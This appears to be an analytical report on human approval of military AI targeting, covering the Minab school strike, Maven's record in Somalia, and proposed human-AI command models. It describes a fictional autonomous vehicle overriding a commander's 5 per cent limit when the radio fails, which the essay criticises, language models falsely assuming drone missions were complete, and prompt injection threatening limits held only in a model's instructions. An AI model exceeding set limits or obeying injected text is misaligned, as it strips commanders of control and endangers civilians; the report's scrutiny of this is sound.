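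### Where the checks failed

Most of the reported failures would fall under target development in NATO's targeting cycle, long before the launch. The analysts who vetted the site apparently relied on years-old information. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a recent satellite image would have been a feasible check if it showed the signs that Semafor's sources called clear.

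The military's target-development platform had alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials repeatedly ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike, as The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, this is the most damaging detail in the case for anyone who relies on human approval, because the platform displayed the right warning and people chose to go on without acting on it. An alert that users can dismiss without checking anything works only if they have the time and the will to check.

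Another safeguard was a staff assigned to look for civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for more detailed planning, maps of where civilians were, and investigations after strikes. The Trump administration later scrapped the plan, according to the site Newswav, and Erfan describes the civilian-protection office as "gutted". Critics of the plan had argued that US planning already took account of the laws of war and that further review made forces less effective. Minab is only limited evidence against that argument, because nobody has shown that a larger office would have reviewed this target.

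The staffing cuts and the reliance on software probably made each other worse. An analyst who spends hours assembling a target file by hand has several chances to come across a playground or a school's website. When software assembles the file in minutes, that incidental checking disappears unless somebody deliberately replaces it, which is harder for an office with fewer people. It is unknown whether the users also showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have overruled it. They may have trusted the software, or doubted it but been under pressure to move on to the next of the hundreds of strikes that Israel and the United States carried out that morning.

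The final approval was the last safeguard. The public does not know who gave it, what that person saw, how long they took, or whether they knew about the alerts. An officer who received a file marked as verified may have had no reason to doubt it, whereas one who knew the intelligence was old and signed anyway would be much more clearly at fault. Only the unpublished review is likely to show which of these happened. In either case, the approval could not make up for the missing verification, because a signature on a target file establishes that someone had the authority to attack, but its value as a safeguard depends on the earlier checks.

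It is also too early to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Armed forces bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated records long before they used AI, and an overworked human team with the same database might have made the same mistake. The case is therefore better evidence about human approval than about the dangers of AI.

### Who has answered for the strike

Anzalone recounts that President Trump first blamed Iran without giving evidence and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment pointed to a US missile. It assigned the investigation to a general from outside US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

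That general, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately.

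Members of Congress have pressed for the report without success. In a letter of 13 July, lawmakers demanded the full, unredacted investigation and a plan to prevent a repetition (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wrote that if the reported toll was right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. The report was still unpublished in late October, and accounts differ on who is holding it. The letter cites press reports that senior Pentagon leaders were still reviewing it, while the broadcaster KEYT reports that Central Command has kept it since April.

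None of these accounts names the person who approved the target, or anyone the military has punished. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. The Pentagon probably knows who approved the target, since it has the records and has interviewed the people involved, so the black-box problem does not explain the silence. Nobody has yet accounted for the strike to the families or to Congress. Human approval meant that someone could answer for the strike, but it gave nobody outside the military the power to make that person do so.

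Central Command has since tightened its targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). Using more AI is a reasonable response to stale records, because software could compare every listed site with recent images far more often than analysts can. It adds a real check if the system blocks a target whenever it finds a conflict, until a named person has resolved the discrepancy. Merely displaying another warning would repeat the safeguard that officials reportedly ignored before Minab. The software also needs information independent of the original record, or it will only confirm any error in it.

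### The earlier record in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI targeting tends to increase or reduce civilian harm. In November 2026 Airwars tried to answer that question with older data from Somalia, where it has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, at an airbase that special forces used. Shabibi's analysis, also published with The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from the summary in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and the last row is calculated from them by division.

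| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, but the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike. Maven could also have increased the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets and speed up attacks on them.

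However, looser US rules for strikes are an obvious rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

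About nine months of the period before Maven already fell under the looser rules, so the comparison makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, researchers cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. He claims that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that claim, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths.

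Reporting on one strike in Syria does connect the software to a particular decision. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge during the raid whether the people inside were fighters, without his own observers having seen it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

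Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Outsiders would need records of which strikes used the software and what happened in each to test that statement, but the Pentagon has not published them.

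## What do the proposed human-AI command models ask of humans and machines?

In Minab, human approval came at the end of a process in which nobody had properly checked what the building was. Three proposals for human-AI command put more of the human judgement at the start, when people set the machine's limits. The first, SYNTHComm (short for synthesized command), comes from two researchers at the US National Defense University. The second is a document that a commander signs before launching an autonomous system, similar to the instructions that patients leave for their doctors. The third treats the machine as a subordinate under mission command. The models differ most over what the machine should do when it encounters something its commander did not foresee, such as the bus that joined the column of trucks.

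### Approval for every attack

SYNTHComm began as a cautious model. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) would let software gather intelligence and classify sensor data fairly freely, but would require a person to evaluate and approve each target and each attack. They argued that AI cannot yet interpret intent accurately or judge the moral weight of consequences, and that every action should remain attributable to human judgement.

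The model has three parts, beginning with performance standards. These cover how accurate the system's inferences are, how fast it responds, and how well it adapts to changing situations and recovers from faults. The system must also stay within legal and ethical limits, and people must be able to trace how it reached each decision. Annett and Giordano think good performance is not enough if nobody can audit it, because the commander can then only watch.

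Correction mechanisms include software that predicts errors, automatic reconfiguration, procedures for a person to step in, and a cutoff that ends the mission. Every anomaly in the system's logic, sensor readings or behaviour must produce a signal that a person can recognise in time to prevent harm. This requirement is hard to meet, because a system that misclassifies a bus as a tank with high confidence may register no anomaly. People may also fail to act on the signals they receive, as the ignored warnings before Minab suggest.

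Three groups share oversight. System architects write the system's logic, operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in contact with the running system and can override or halt it. For a drone that targets trucks, the architects would decide how it distinguishes a truck from a bus, the commander would choose the stretch of road and the hours, and a supervisor would approve or refuse each target. The system would log its actions, the sequence of its decisions and the operators' inputs, so investigators could later work out which group had made a mistake.

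Annett and Giordano admit that this slows the machine down, but they think the delay is worth it because only people can assess proportionality. They took an even firmer line two months later in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025). When an AI agent in a military system does something useful that nobody programmed or expected, they regard it as "insubordination by algorithm" because it can exceed the commander's intent, though software companies may welcome such behaviour. They also argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace of a fight, whereas machines built for speed may escalate it by reacting to each other.

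### From approval to design

By April 2026, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) had matched the human role to the system's degree of autonomy in a table of five levels, condensed here.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | What the model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decide directly | Checking and interpreting the output |
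| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts outcomes, shapes plans | Decide, with structured reliance on the AI | Questioning the model's assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Watch and intervene | Fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Design and authorise beforehand | Built-in ethical limits and a structure for accountability |
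| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Institutional control, validation before deployment, limits in doctrine |

The risks also change from level to level. Software that ranks options influences how people see a situation before they begin to deliberate, as when an officer receives a list of targets from Maven. At the supervisory level, people may slip into passive monitoring. When the system chooses and acts by itself, responsibility spreads across everyone who designed or authorised it. Annett and Giordano argue that danger comes from weak human engagement more than from autonomy itself, but in their table the people at the top two levels do most of their work before the action starts.

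The approval rule had also become looser. People would now have to approve actions at "defined escalation thresholds", and a force could raise or lower a system's autonomy according to the risk and the time available. A drone might follow trucks for hours by itself and need permission for any attack, or only for an attack near a village. Annett and Giordano did not say where to set the thresholds, which largely determine how much protection the rule provides. Their definition of meaningful involvement covers people who can understand, challenge or override an output "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Someone who helped design the software months earlier could therefore count as meaningfully involved in an attack.

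*Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026) rejects the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, calling it "as obvious as it is wrong". It argues that by the time an AI system asks for permission, it may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets, leaving the person few real choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. The article concludes that engineers should build human preferences, including the commander's intent, into the software beforehand.

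Authority then becomes what Annett and Giordano call a "continuously engineered property of the system". Commanders exercise it by setting constraints, deciding how to validate them, and specifying when the system should change state. The less people interact with the system directly, the denser and more precise these constraints have to be. People remain accountable for the design as well as for individual decisions. But Annett and Giordano describe no procedure for someone to stop a particular attack.

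Their diagnosis fits what happened at Minab and is a good reason to govern the earlier steps. It is a weaker reason to give up the final approval, because a force could govern those steps and still require approval, accepting some delay before each attack. A supervisor who sees the bus can still refuse the attack, even if software chose the road and positioned the drone.

Annett and Giordano seem to have returned to something like this view by August. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) assign much of the observing, interpreting and executing to machines, while a human supervises the whole cycle, sets its intent, parameters and criteria for engagement, and keeps direct control at the point of decision. Letting a machine make that decision would gain speed but give up accountability for the use of force, which they call "an unacceptable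 exchange". The essay is about cognitive warfare, the contest over how people think and decide, and does not mention SYNTHComm, so it does not formally retract the May version.

A journal article on the model, *AI Versus AI* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), also came out in August, in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Research*. The university describes it as a "dialectical command framework" that combines human cognition with AI and is meant to realign the ethics of using force. The article's date doesn't reliably show which version is current, because in September 2025 Annett and Giordano had already listed an article with nearly the same title as in press at a different journal. A handbook chapter, *SYNTHComm* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), keeps human intent and accountability primary, with AI providing speed and scale. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military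 Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) fits SYNTHComm into the US Army's standard planning process by defining complementary roles within it.

A force that wanted to adopt SYNTHComm would first have to choose between the September 2025 model, in which a person approves every attack, and the May 2026 model, which does not require that approval.

### Behaviour as a spectrum

The May version uses some mathematics from audio engineering. A recording contains slow vibrations, heard as low notes, and fast ones, heard as high notes, and an equaliser turns each range up or down. The Breaking Defense article applies the same idea to a machine's behaviour.

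The function A(f) describes how much of the system's activity occurs at each frequency f. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy constraints and long-term objectives. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local conditions and sudden opportunities. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly the system expresses each kind of behaviour, depending on the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying W to A gives S(f), the system's actual behaviour. Engineers normally apply a weighting function by multiplying, which gives:

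S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Take an invented example, a drone looking for trucks, with its behaviour divided into three bands.

| Band | A | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: keeping to the mission and the assigned area | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium: changing route or following a different truck | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fast: reacting to a vehicle that suddenly appears | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The weights leave the drone's commitment to its mission unchanged, halve its tendency to change plans, and nearly eliminate its sudden reactions. A commander who wanted a more responsive drone could raise the last weight from 0.1 to 0.9, which would raise S in that band to 0.54.

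The arithmetic is easy, but Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure A in a real machine or what its units would be. They also do not explain how to assign a real decision to a band. For example, firing at a vehicle takes a moment, which suggests a high frequency, but the drone may be applying target criteria that a commander set weeks before.

Even with good measurements, the weights would act on how quickly behaviour changes, and speed has little to do with whether an action is right. Firing at a bus and breaking off an attack because a bus has appeared are both fast reactions, and a weight of 0.1 on the fast band would suppress both equally. It is also unclear what 0.06 would mean for an attack, which either happens or does not. It could mean a low probability of firing or requiring much stronger evidence before firing, and these would produce very different weapons.

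Annett and Giordano place the commander's intent among the slow components of the agent's own behaviour, which the weighting then preserves. This works only if the machine has absorbed the intent correctly, because the weighting also preserves any mistake engineers made in translating it. The formula also assumes that a commander's intent can be turned into rules at all, which is a separate problem.

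The article also defines its terms in two ways. In the main text, S(f) is the resulting behaviour. In the figure caption, S(f) stands for "supervisory constraints", A(f) for autonomy, and frequency for how much the operating conditions vary. Under the caption's definition, S is an input from people, so it cannot be the product of W and A. According to the caption, influence also shifts from supervision to the machine as conditions become more dynamic. The machine would then have the most freedom in sudden, confusing situations, where the weights in the drone example give it the least. The main text allows for either, because W can strengthen or weaken fast behaviour.

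Annett and Giordano say that their group is adding fuzzy logic, a form of mathematics in which a statement can be partly true. Control could then be split, say, 70 per cent human and 30 per cent machine, and the split could shift with confidence and risk. This might help a system blend advice from several sources, but someone would still have to set the percentage at which it may fire. For now, the formula is an analogy for how built-in control might work, and engineers could not build a system from it.

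### Orders signed before launch

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the Australian research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems, treats advance limits as a problem of timing. In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) points out that some systems, such as those used in missile defence and cyber operations, act faster than people can follow. An underwater drone crossing the deep ocean at a few knots does so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention, and a swarm does too many things at once. In all these cases, someone watching live is badly placed to take responsibility. Devitt asks whether a commander could instead make the decisions earlier, at a pace that suits human thought, and still be responsible for what the machine does later.

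Devitt takes medicine as the precedent for her advance control directive. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they become unable to decide. Others act on the patient's decision later, and the consequences can include death. Devitt's directive would similarly govern an autonomous system while nobody can reach it.

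Before writing one, the commander works with lawyers, technologists, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They run the system through many scenarios, slowing down a cyber operation so the commander can examine each decision, or speeding up a long voyage so the important moments come close together. They then decide which actions the system may take and what should trigger them. They also have to consider failures to act. In Devitt's example, an autonomous vessel is near a stranded boat with Australian citizens on board, and helping them would give away its position.

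Devitt divides the work between planners and machine using eight functions of command listed by the military historian Martin van Creveld, from collecting information to monitoring the result. Planners compile what is known about the enemy, the weather and the terrain, and the machine later looks for differences between that baseline and what its sensors detect. Planners work out responses to imagined situations, and the machine compares the real situation with the imagined ones and chooses among the authorised responses. Planners also check in simulation that the machine has interpreted its orders properly. After launch, the machine carries out the orders, keeps a record, and hands it over when contact resumes.

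The directive itself would contain roughly the following:

- a description of the system, including its range, sensors and vulnerabilities;
- the terrain, weather and team that it needs;
- the missions it may carry out, and their parameters;
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for the functions the manufacturer designed, and who for the behaviour the commander authorised;
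- safety procedures;
- arrangements for recovering a damaged machine;
- what the machine must record for later review.

The commander signs the directive, and senior leaders need to understand at least its main decision points and parameters. Once the machine is out of contact, nobody at headquarters can intervene, but the directive may give soldiers near the machine a duty to watch it and step in.

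Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information, selected to suit an agenda, could not be morally responsible for what they signed. The test is similar to one for medical directives, which carry less legal weight if the patient discussed them only once. This safeguard is important, but it also gives commanders a possible excuse, so an inquiry would need a record of what the experts told them.

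Devitt herself cites the best evidence against her idea, which also comes from medicine. Advance care directives have been of some use for people with dementia and for elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. But she cites "a wealth of evidence" that they have no clear link to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change rapidly near the end of life, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover the possible combinations of illness, prognosis and treatment. Devitt replies that forces can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind or deviate from the actions the commander authorised.

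This reply deals with only part of the difficulty. The machine will not depart from its instructions, but circumstances will still change, and it will then carry out an outdated instruction exactly. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces, and concludes that autonomous systems need to be agile too. But a machine that cannot depart from its instructions seems unable to be agile unless the planners have foreseen most of what might happen.

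Unlike the machine, a patient is also protected by trusted relatives and doctors, who read the directive and can work out what she would have wanted in a situation it does not mention. The two directives also differ in authority, because a patient decides about her own body, whereas the people on the road never agreed to the commander's directive. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders do not risk their own lives by signing, and answers that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks may make commanders careful, but their authority over other people's lives has to come from the law of armed conflict, as it does for any other order.

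The directive is probably most useful for narrow tasks in places that change little. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship. The column of trucks is a harder case. A directive could forbid attacks on any column containing a civilian vehicle, but the planners would have to anticipate mixed columns and the weapon would have to recognise the bus.

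Devitt proposes the directive as a method and sets no particular legal or ethical limits. Australia, her case study, has not adopted it. She also describes war-game software that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages so that forces can study decisions made with bad information. Some of the rehearsal she wants is therefore feasible, but the software still needed development when she wrote, and she does not present it as a test of directives.

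### A machine with a mission

Hepworth and colleagues adopted Devitt's phrase but based their version of the directive on mission command. Her directive specifies what a machine may do in a range of scenarios, while theirs would give the machine a purpose and limits and let it work out the actions. The machine could also delegate parts of its mission to other machines. They argue that constant human supervision wastes the advantages of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to jam.

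To show how this might work, they describe a fictional evacuation. A soldier is unconscious and needs immediate surgery, but enemy anti-aircraft weapons rule out a helicopter. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle, which engineers have trained and certified for such missions over the preceding months. A medic loads the casualty, and the casualty's vital signs appear on the medic's tablet and the vehicle's console. The commander then explains the mission aloud in ordinary language.

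The vehicle proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The second runs under trees, where debris may block the track. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and might drain the vehicle's power. The commander can see each route's likely travel time, chance of detection, energy needs and risk of breakdown. She adjusts some settings to explore the trade-offs, then chooses the route under the trees.

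Her order gives concealment priority over speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, it must notify her and make a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main constraints back to her, as a human subordinate would, and sets off.

The track is drier than expected, so the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which is within the limit for deciding by itself, and it sends a short message. Then it comes to a fallen tree. A detour would add 7 per cent, which is over the limit, so it asks the commander for guidance, but the message fails because the vehicle has entered an area without communications. It starts the detour anyway, judging that delay would put the casualty at risk. The commander receives the news partway through the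 detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the field hospital.

The story is a good argument for delegation, because waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier and a sensible human driver would have done what the vehicle did. The story also shows how a person can intervene at several stages, by choosing the route, setting the limits that trigger a report, and confirming or refusing a change when the radio works.

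But at the decisive moment the vehicle exceeds a limit its commander set. Hepworth and colleagues approve of this, treating the loss of contact as a reason for the vehicle to act more freely and relax constraints that stand in the way of the mission. A few extra minutes on a forest track matter little, but an armed machine that followed the same principle could attack outside its assigned area because the target was important and nobody answered the radio. An enemy could then loosen the weapon's limits by jamming the radio.

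The lieutenant at the bridge could leave his post when the radio was dead, but the ban on firing into the village still held. A machine would also need to distinguish limits it may exceed for the sake of the mission, such as the 5 per cent rule, from limits that always hold, such as a ban on attacking civilian vehicles. Hepworth and colleagues mention legal and ethical guardrails, but their story does not test any, because the vehicle is unarmed and never has to choose between its mission and somebody else's life.

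Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of how far the principles of mission command apply to machines. They change his "yes and no" verdicts on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative to "yes", with qualifications for two of the four. Mutual trust remains a "no", since the commander can have confidence in the vehicle but the vehicle cannot trust her. The revision rests partly on recent advances in AI. The fictional evacuation is weak evidence for it, though, because the writers gave the vehicle the ability to understand its orders.

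Researchers who study shared understanding between people and robots have measured it only on the human side, mostly with questionnaires. Nobody has settled how to define or measure what the machine understands, which is a serious gap in a command model that relies on the machine to interpret a spoken order.

### Supervision or teaming?

The models lead to different results if the bus joins the column of trucks while the radio is dead.

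| Model | Last human decision before an attack | What happens to the bus |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTHComm, September 2025 | A supervisor approves the target | No attack, because nobody can approve it |
| SYNTHComm, May 2026 | People design and adjust the software's constraints | Depends on the constraints in the software |
| Advance control directive | The commander signs before launch | Depends on whether the planners foresaw mixed columns |
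| Meaningful human command | The commander gives a mission, with limits that trigger a report | Depends on how the machine interprets her intent |

Only the first version is sure to spare the bus, but it also lets the trucks escape. The others can still attack without contact, which is what forces want from autonomy, but each relies on different people or machines to have anticipated the problem.

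These differences reflect two ideas of human control. Andreas Tsamados, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo compared them in *Human Control of AI Systems* (2024), using examples from defence and security. Under supervisory control, a person oversees the machine and corrects it. In human-machine teaming, people and machines work on a task together and influence each other's behaviour. Tsamados and his colleagues were especially concerned with foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets, can do many kinds of task and can respond differently to the same input. They concluded that control over AI is better understood as the product of human-machine teaming than as supervision by humans alone.

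The evacuation comes close to their idea. The vehicle suggests routes, the commander questions and adjusts them, and what each learns changes the plan. Devitt's model has a similar exchange during planning, when the commander watches the machine in simulation and revises the directive. After launch, the directive serves as supervision, which suits a predictable machine better than a foundation model. Devitt acknowledges that a prior agreement may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

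Teaming's own weakness is that it needs communication. Hepworth and colleagues consider communication necessary, yet they recommend their model partly for places where the enemy jams the radio. When the evacuation vehicle lost contact, the teamwork stopped and the vehicle had to act alone on its last instructions. The commander then depended on limits set in advance, as she would have with a directive.

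Treating machines as teammates may also lead people to misjudge them. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might decide it has grown attached to him and treat it like a military dog, when a quirk in its training has made it favour a familiar signal. This mistake is harmless with a supply vehicle, but soldiers who believed an armed machine understood them might give it vaguer orders than it could safely interpret.

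Lushenko and Sparrow, cited by Hepworth and colleagues, found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the machines than in one where a machine directed the humans. All three models fit this preference because they put the human in charge, but the finding does not show that such teams perform well.

Annett and Giordano's essays, Devitt's chapter and the evacuation story report no trial with real commanders and machines. A useful trial would give the same commanders the same simulated road under each model, then add a bus, an outdated map or a lost radio link after launch. Researchers could count the wrongful attacks and the missed targets. They could also ask the commanders beforehand to predict what the machine would do in each case, to check whether they understood the limits they had set.

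## Can a commander's intent be written as limits that a machine will follow?

A commander who sends a weapon out of radio contact can influence it only through the limits she set before launch. She can restrict the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the expected civilian harm, and she can set conditions for stopping. A machine can check part of each limit by measurement, but the rest needs judgement.

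| Limit | What a machine can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Shape, heat, movement or radar signal | Whether a military truck is carrying ammunition or wounded soldiers |
| Area | Its own position relative to a boundary | Whether this is still a reasonable place to attack |
| Duration | Time since launch | Whether the situation has changed too much before the time is up |
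| Number of attacks | Weapons fired | Whether another attack is still necessary |
| Expected civilian harm | Whether an estimate exceeds a fixed maximum | Whether the harm would be excessive for the military advantage |
| Conditions for stopping | A recall signal, a lost link, low fuel | Whether someone is surrendering, or the purpose has lapsed |

Even measurable limits can fail. An enemy can feed false signals to satellite navigation, and a language model may handle time badly. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports 1,037 scored trials with a language model in command of a drone and concludes that "a model has no clock, so timing belongs to code beneath it". In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), language models running missions for groups of drones repeatedly assumed that a task was complete without checking, or tried to end the mission with drones still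 in the air. The developers added automatic prompts that made the models check again.

Both results are reasons to put measurable limits in ordinary code that the language model cannot change. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* describes ROSClaw, a design that places a layer of software between the model and the robot and checks every action against a safety envelope before it runs. A similar layer could stop a weapon from firing outside its area or after its deadline, whatever the language model recommended.

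### Forty vehicles on a road

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack the military vehicles on a stretch of road with 4 military vehicles and 36 civilian ones. Its classifier, the software that sorts vehicles into types, finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones as military, so its overall accuracy is 95 per cent.

If the weapon attacks everything the classifier flags, it will on average make 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 correct attacks and 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 wrong ones. So about 32 per cent of its attacks (1.8 out of 5.6) hit civilian vehicles. The share is this high because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones nine to one.

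| Civilian vehicles present | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 32% |
| 36 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 4 | 5% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% |

If engineers halved the rate of false flags, almost one attack in five would still be wrong. To bring that share down to 5 per cent on the busy road, they would have to cut the false-flag rate to about 0.6 per cent, a ninefold improvement. The commander can get the same result with the original classifier by choosing a road with only 4 civilian vehicles. The choice of area therefore matters as much as the classifier's accuracy, and a commander who knows these numbers and picks the busy road may be at fault even if the weapon works as specified.

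A maximum of two attacks would reduce the expected number of wrong ones from 1.8 to about 0.6, but each attack would still have roughly a one in three chance of being wrong. A limit on duration can matter more. If the military vehicles stay where they are and 36 new civilian vehicles arrive every hour, each additional hour adds 1.8 wrong attacks and hardly any correct ones. After three hours, more than half of the weapon's attacks have been wrong.

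A stopping condition could help a great deal here. The classifier is unreliable about any single vehicle it flags, but it can easily detect that the road is busy, since it would label about 34 of the 40 vehicles civilian. If the commander forbade all attacks whenever the classifier counted more than ten civilian vehicles, the weapon would almost certainly hold its fire.

This arithmetic assumes that the test results hold on this road and that the errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. A classifier that mistakes one bus for a truck will probably mistake the next bus too, and an enemy who learns what the classifier looks for will disguise his trucks to fool it.

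### Proportionality and surrender

A commander can also set a maximum for expected civilian harm, say two deaths per attack, and the weapon can compare its own estimate with that number. But she chose two based on the military advantage she expected from destroying a truck that morning, when the trucks were supplying guns that threatened her troops. If the guns have not fired for hours, destroying a truck may bring much less advantage, and two deaths may be excessive. The weapon will keep applying the old maximum unless it can reassess the advantage, which depends on the rest of the campaign.

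Surrender is difficult for another reason. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and people show this in many ways. Software could look for a white flag, but a truck crew might wave a shirt, climb out and walk away with their hands up, or not know that a machine is watching them. With a narrow rule, the weapon will kill some people who have surrendered, but a broad rule lets the enemy protect his trucks by hanging sheets on them.

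A commander can keep the weapon in contact with a person who can make these judgements, or use it where they are seldom needed, such as against missiles over open sea.

### Orders in words and orders in code

Someone also has to put the commander's intent into a form the machine can use, a step that SYNTHComm's weighting function assumes has been done. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone (2026) argues that ordinary language is a poor medium for commanding machines because words often have several meanings and speakers leave out much of what they mean, expecting listeners to know the context. For example, an order to "clear the road by noon" could mean turning traffic back, destroying the vehicles or removing the wrecks. Soldiers who have trained together will usually know which is meant. Programming languages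 avoid the problem because each expression has one meaning and the programmer has to spell everything out.

Armed forces already make their language a little more like code by using fixed formats for orders and having the receiver of a radio message read it back. Freestone would also have an AI system paraphrase its orders before it acts. He treats this as a minimum safeguard and admits that a correct paraphrase does not guarantee a correct action. Paraphrasing also cannot recover intentions that the commander never stated. One of Freestone's examples is that a unit should avoid casualties, which people with shared training take for granted.

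He also describes a security problem called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its data both as text, so an enemy can hide instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. This threatens any limit that exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions. A limit written in separate code is much less exposed.

Freestone concludes that armed forces should use language models for tasks such as summarising and translating, and keep them out of battlefield decisions. He argues that natural language will remain ambiguous even as models improve. This is too pessimistic, because ambiguity depends on the listener's context as well as the wording. A model given the map, the doctrine and the previous week's orders can infer more than one given a single line. But its inferences about what the commander left out may still be wrong, and if the radio is dead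 she will not learn what they were until afterwards. She can leave less to inference by spelling out more, but then she has to foresee more herself and gets less of the initiative that mission command is supposed to provide.

Robert Bunker examined that trade-off in a 2020 paper published by the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), which assessed machines against seven principles of mission command. In the table that Hepworth and colleagues drew from his paper, machines can meet two of the principles, competence and risk acceptance, but not mutual trust. The other four are rated "yes and no", and Hepworth and colleagues later raised those ratings.

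Viher (2020), who reviewed the paper for a Croatian journal, explains the mixed ratings. Machines can share an understanding of a situation's logic but not of its morality. They can follow intent and orders, and use initiative, only where the problem is mathematically well defined. They fail on trust because it is an emotional bond that grows out of shared experience.

Bunker's "well defined" problems are largely those that a machine can solve by measuring. He wrote before language models could take a spoken order and propose three routes, but better language processing does not make a battlefield well defined. The rating for risk acceptance also seems too high. A machine can calculate the risk of an attack, but accepting that risk means deciding that the possible loss is worth it and being prepared to answer for the decision. All these ratings are expert opinion, and Bunker recommended simulations,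 exercises and war games to test the ideas.

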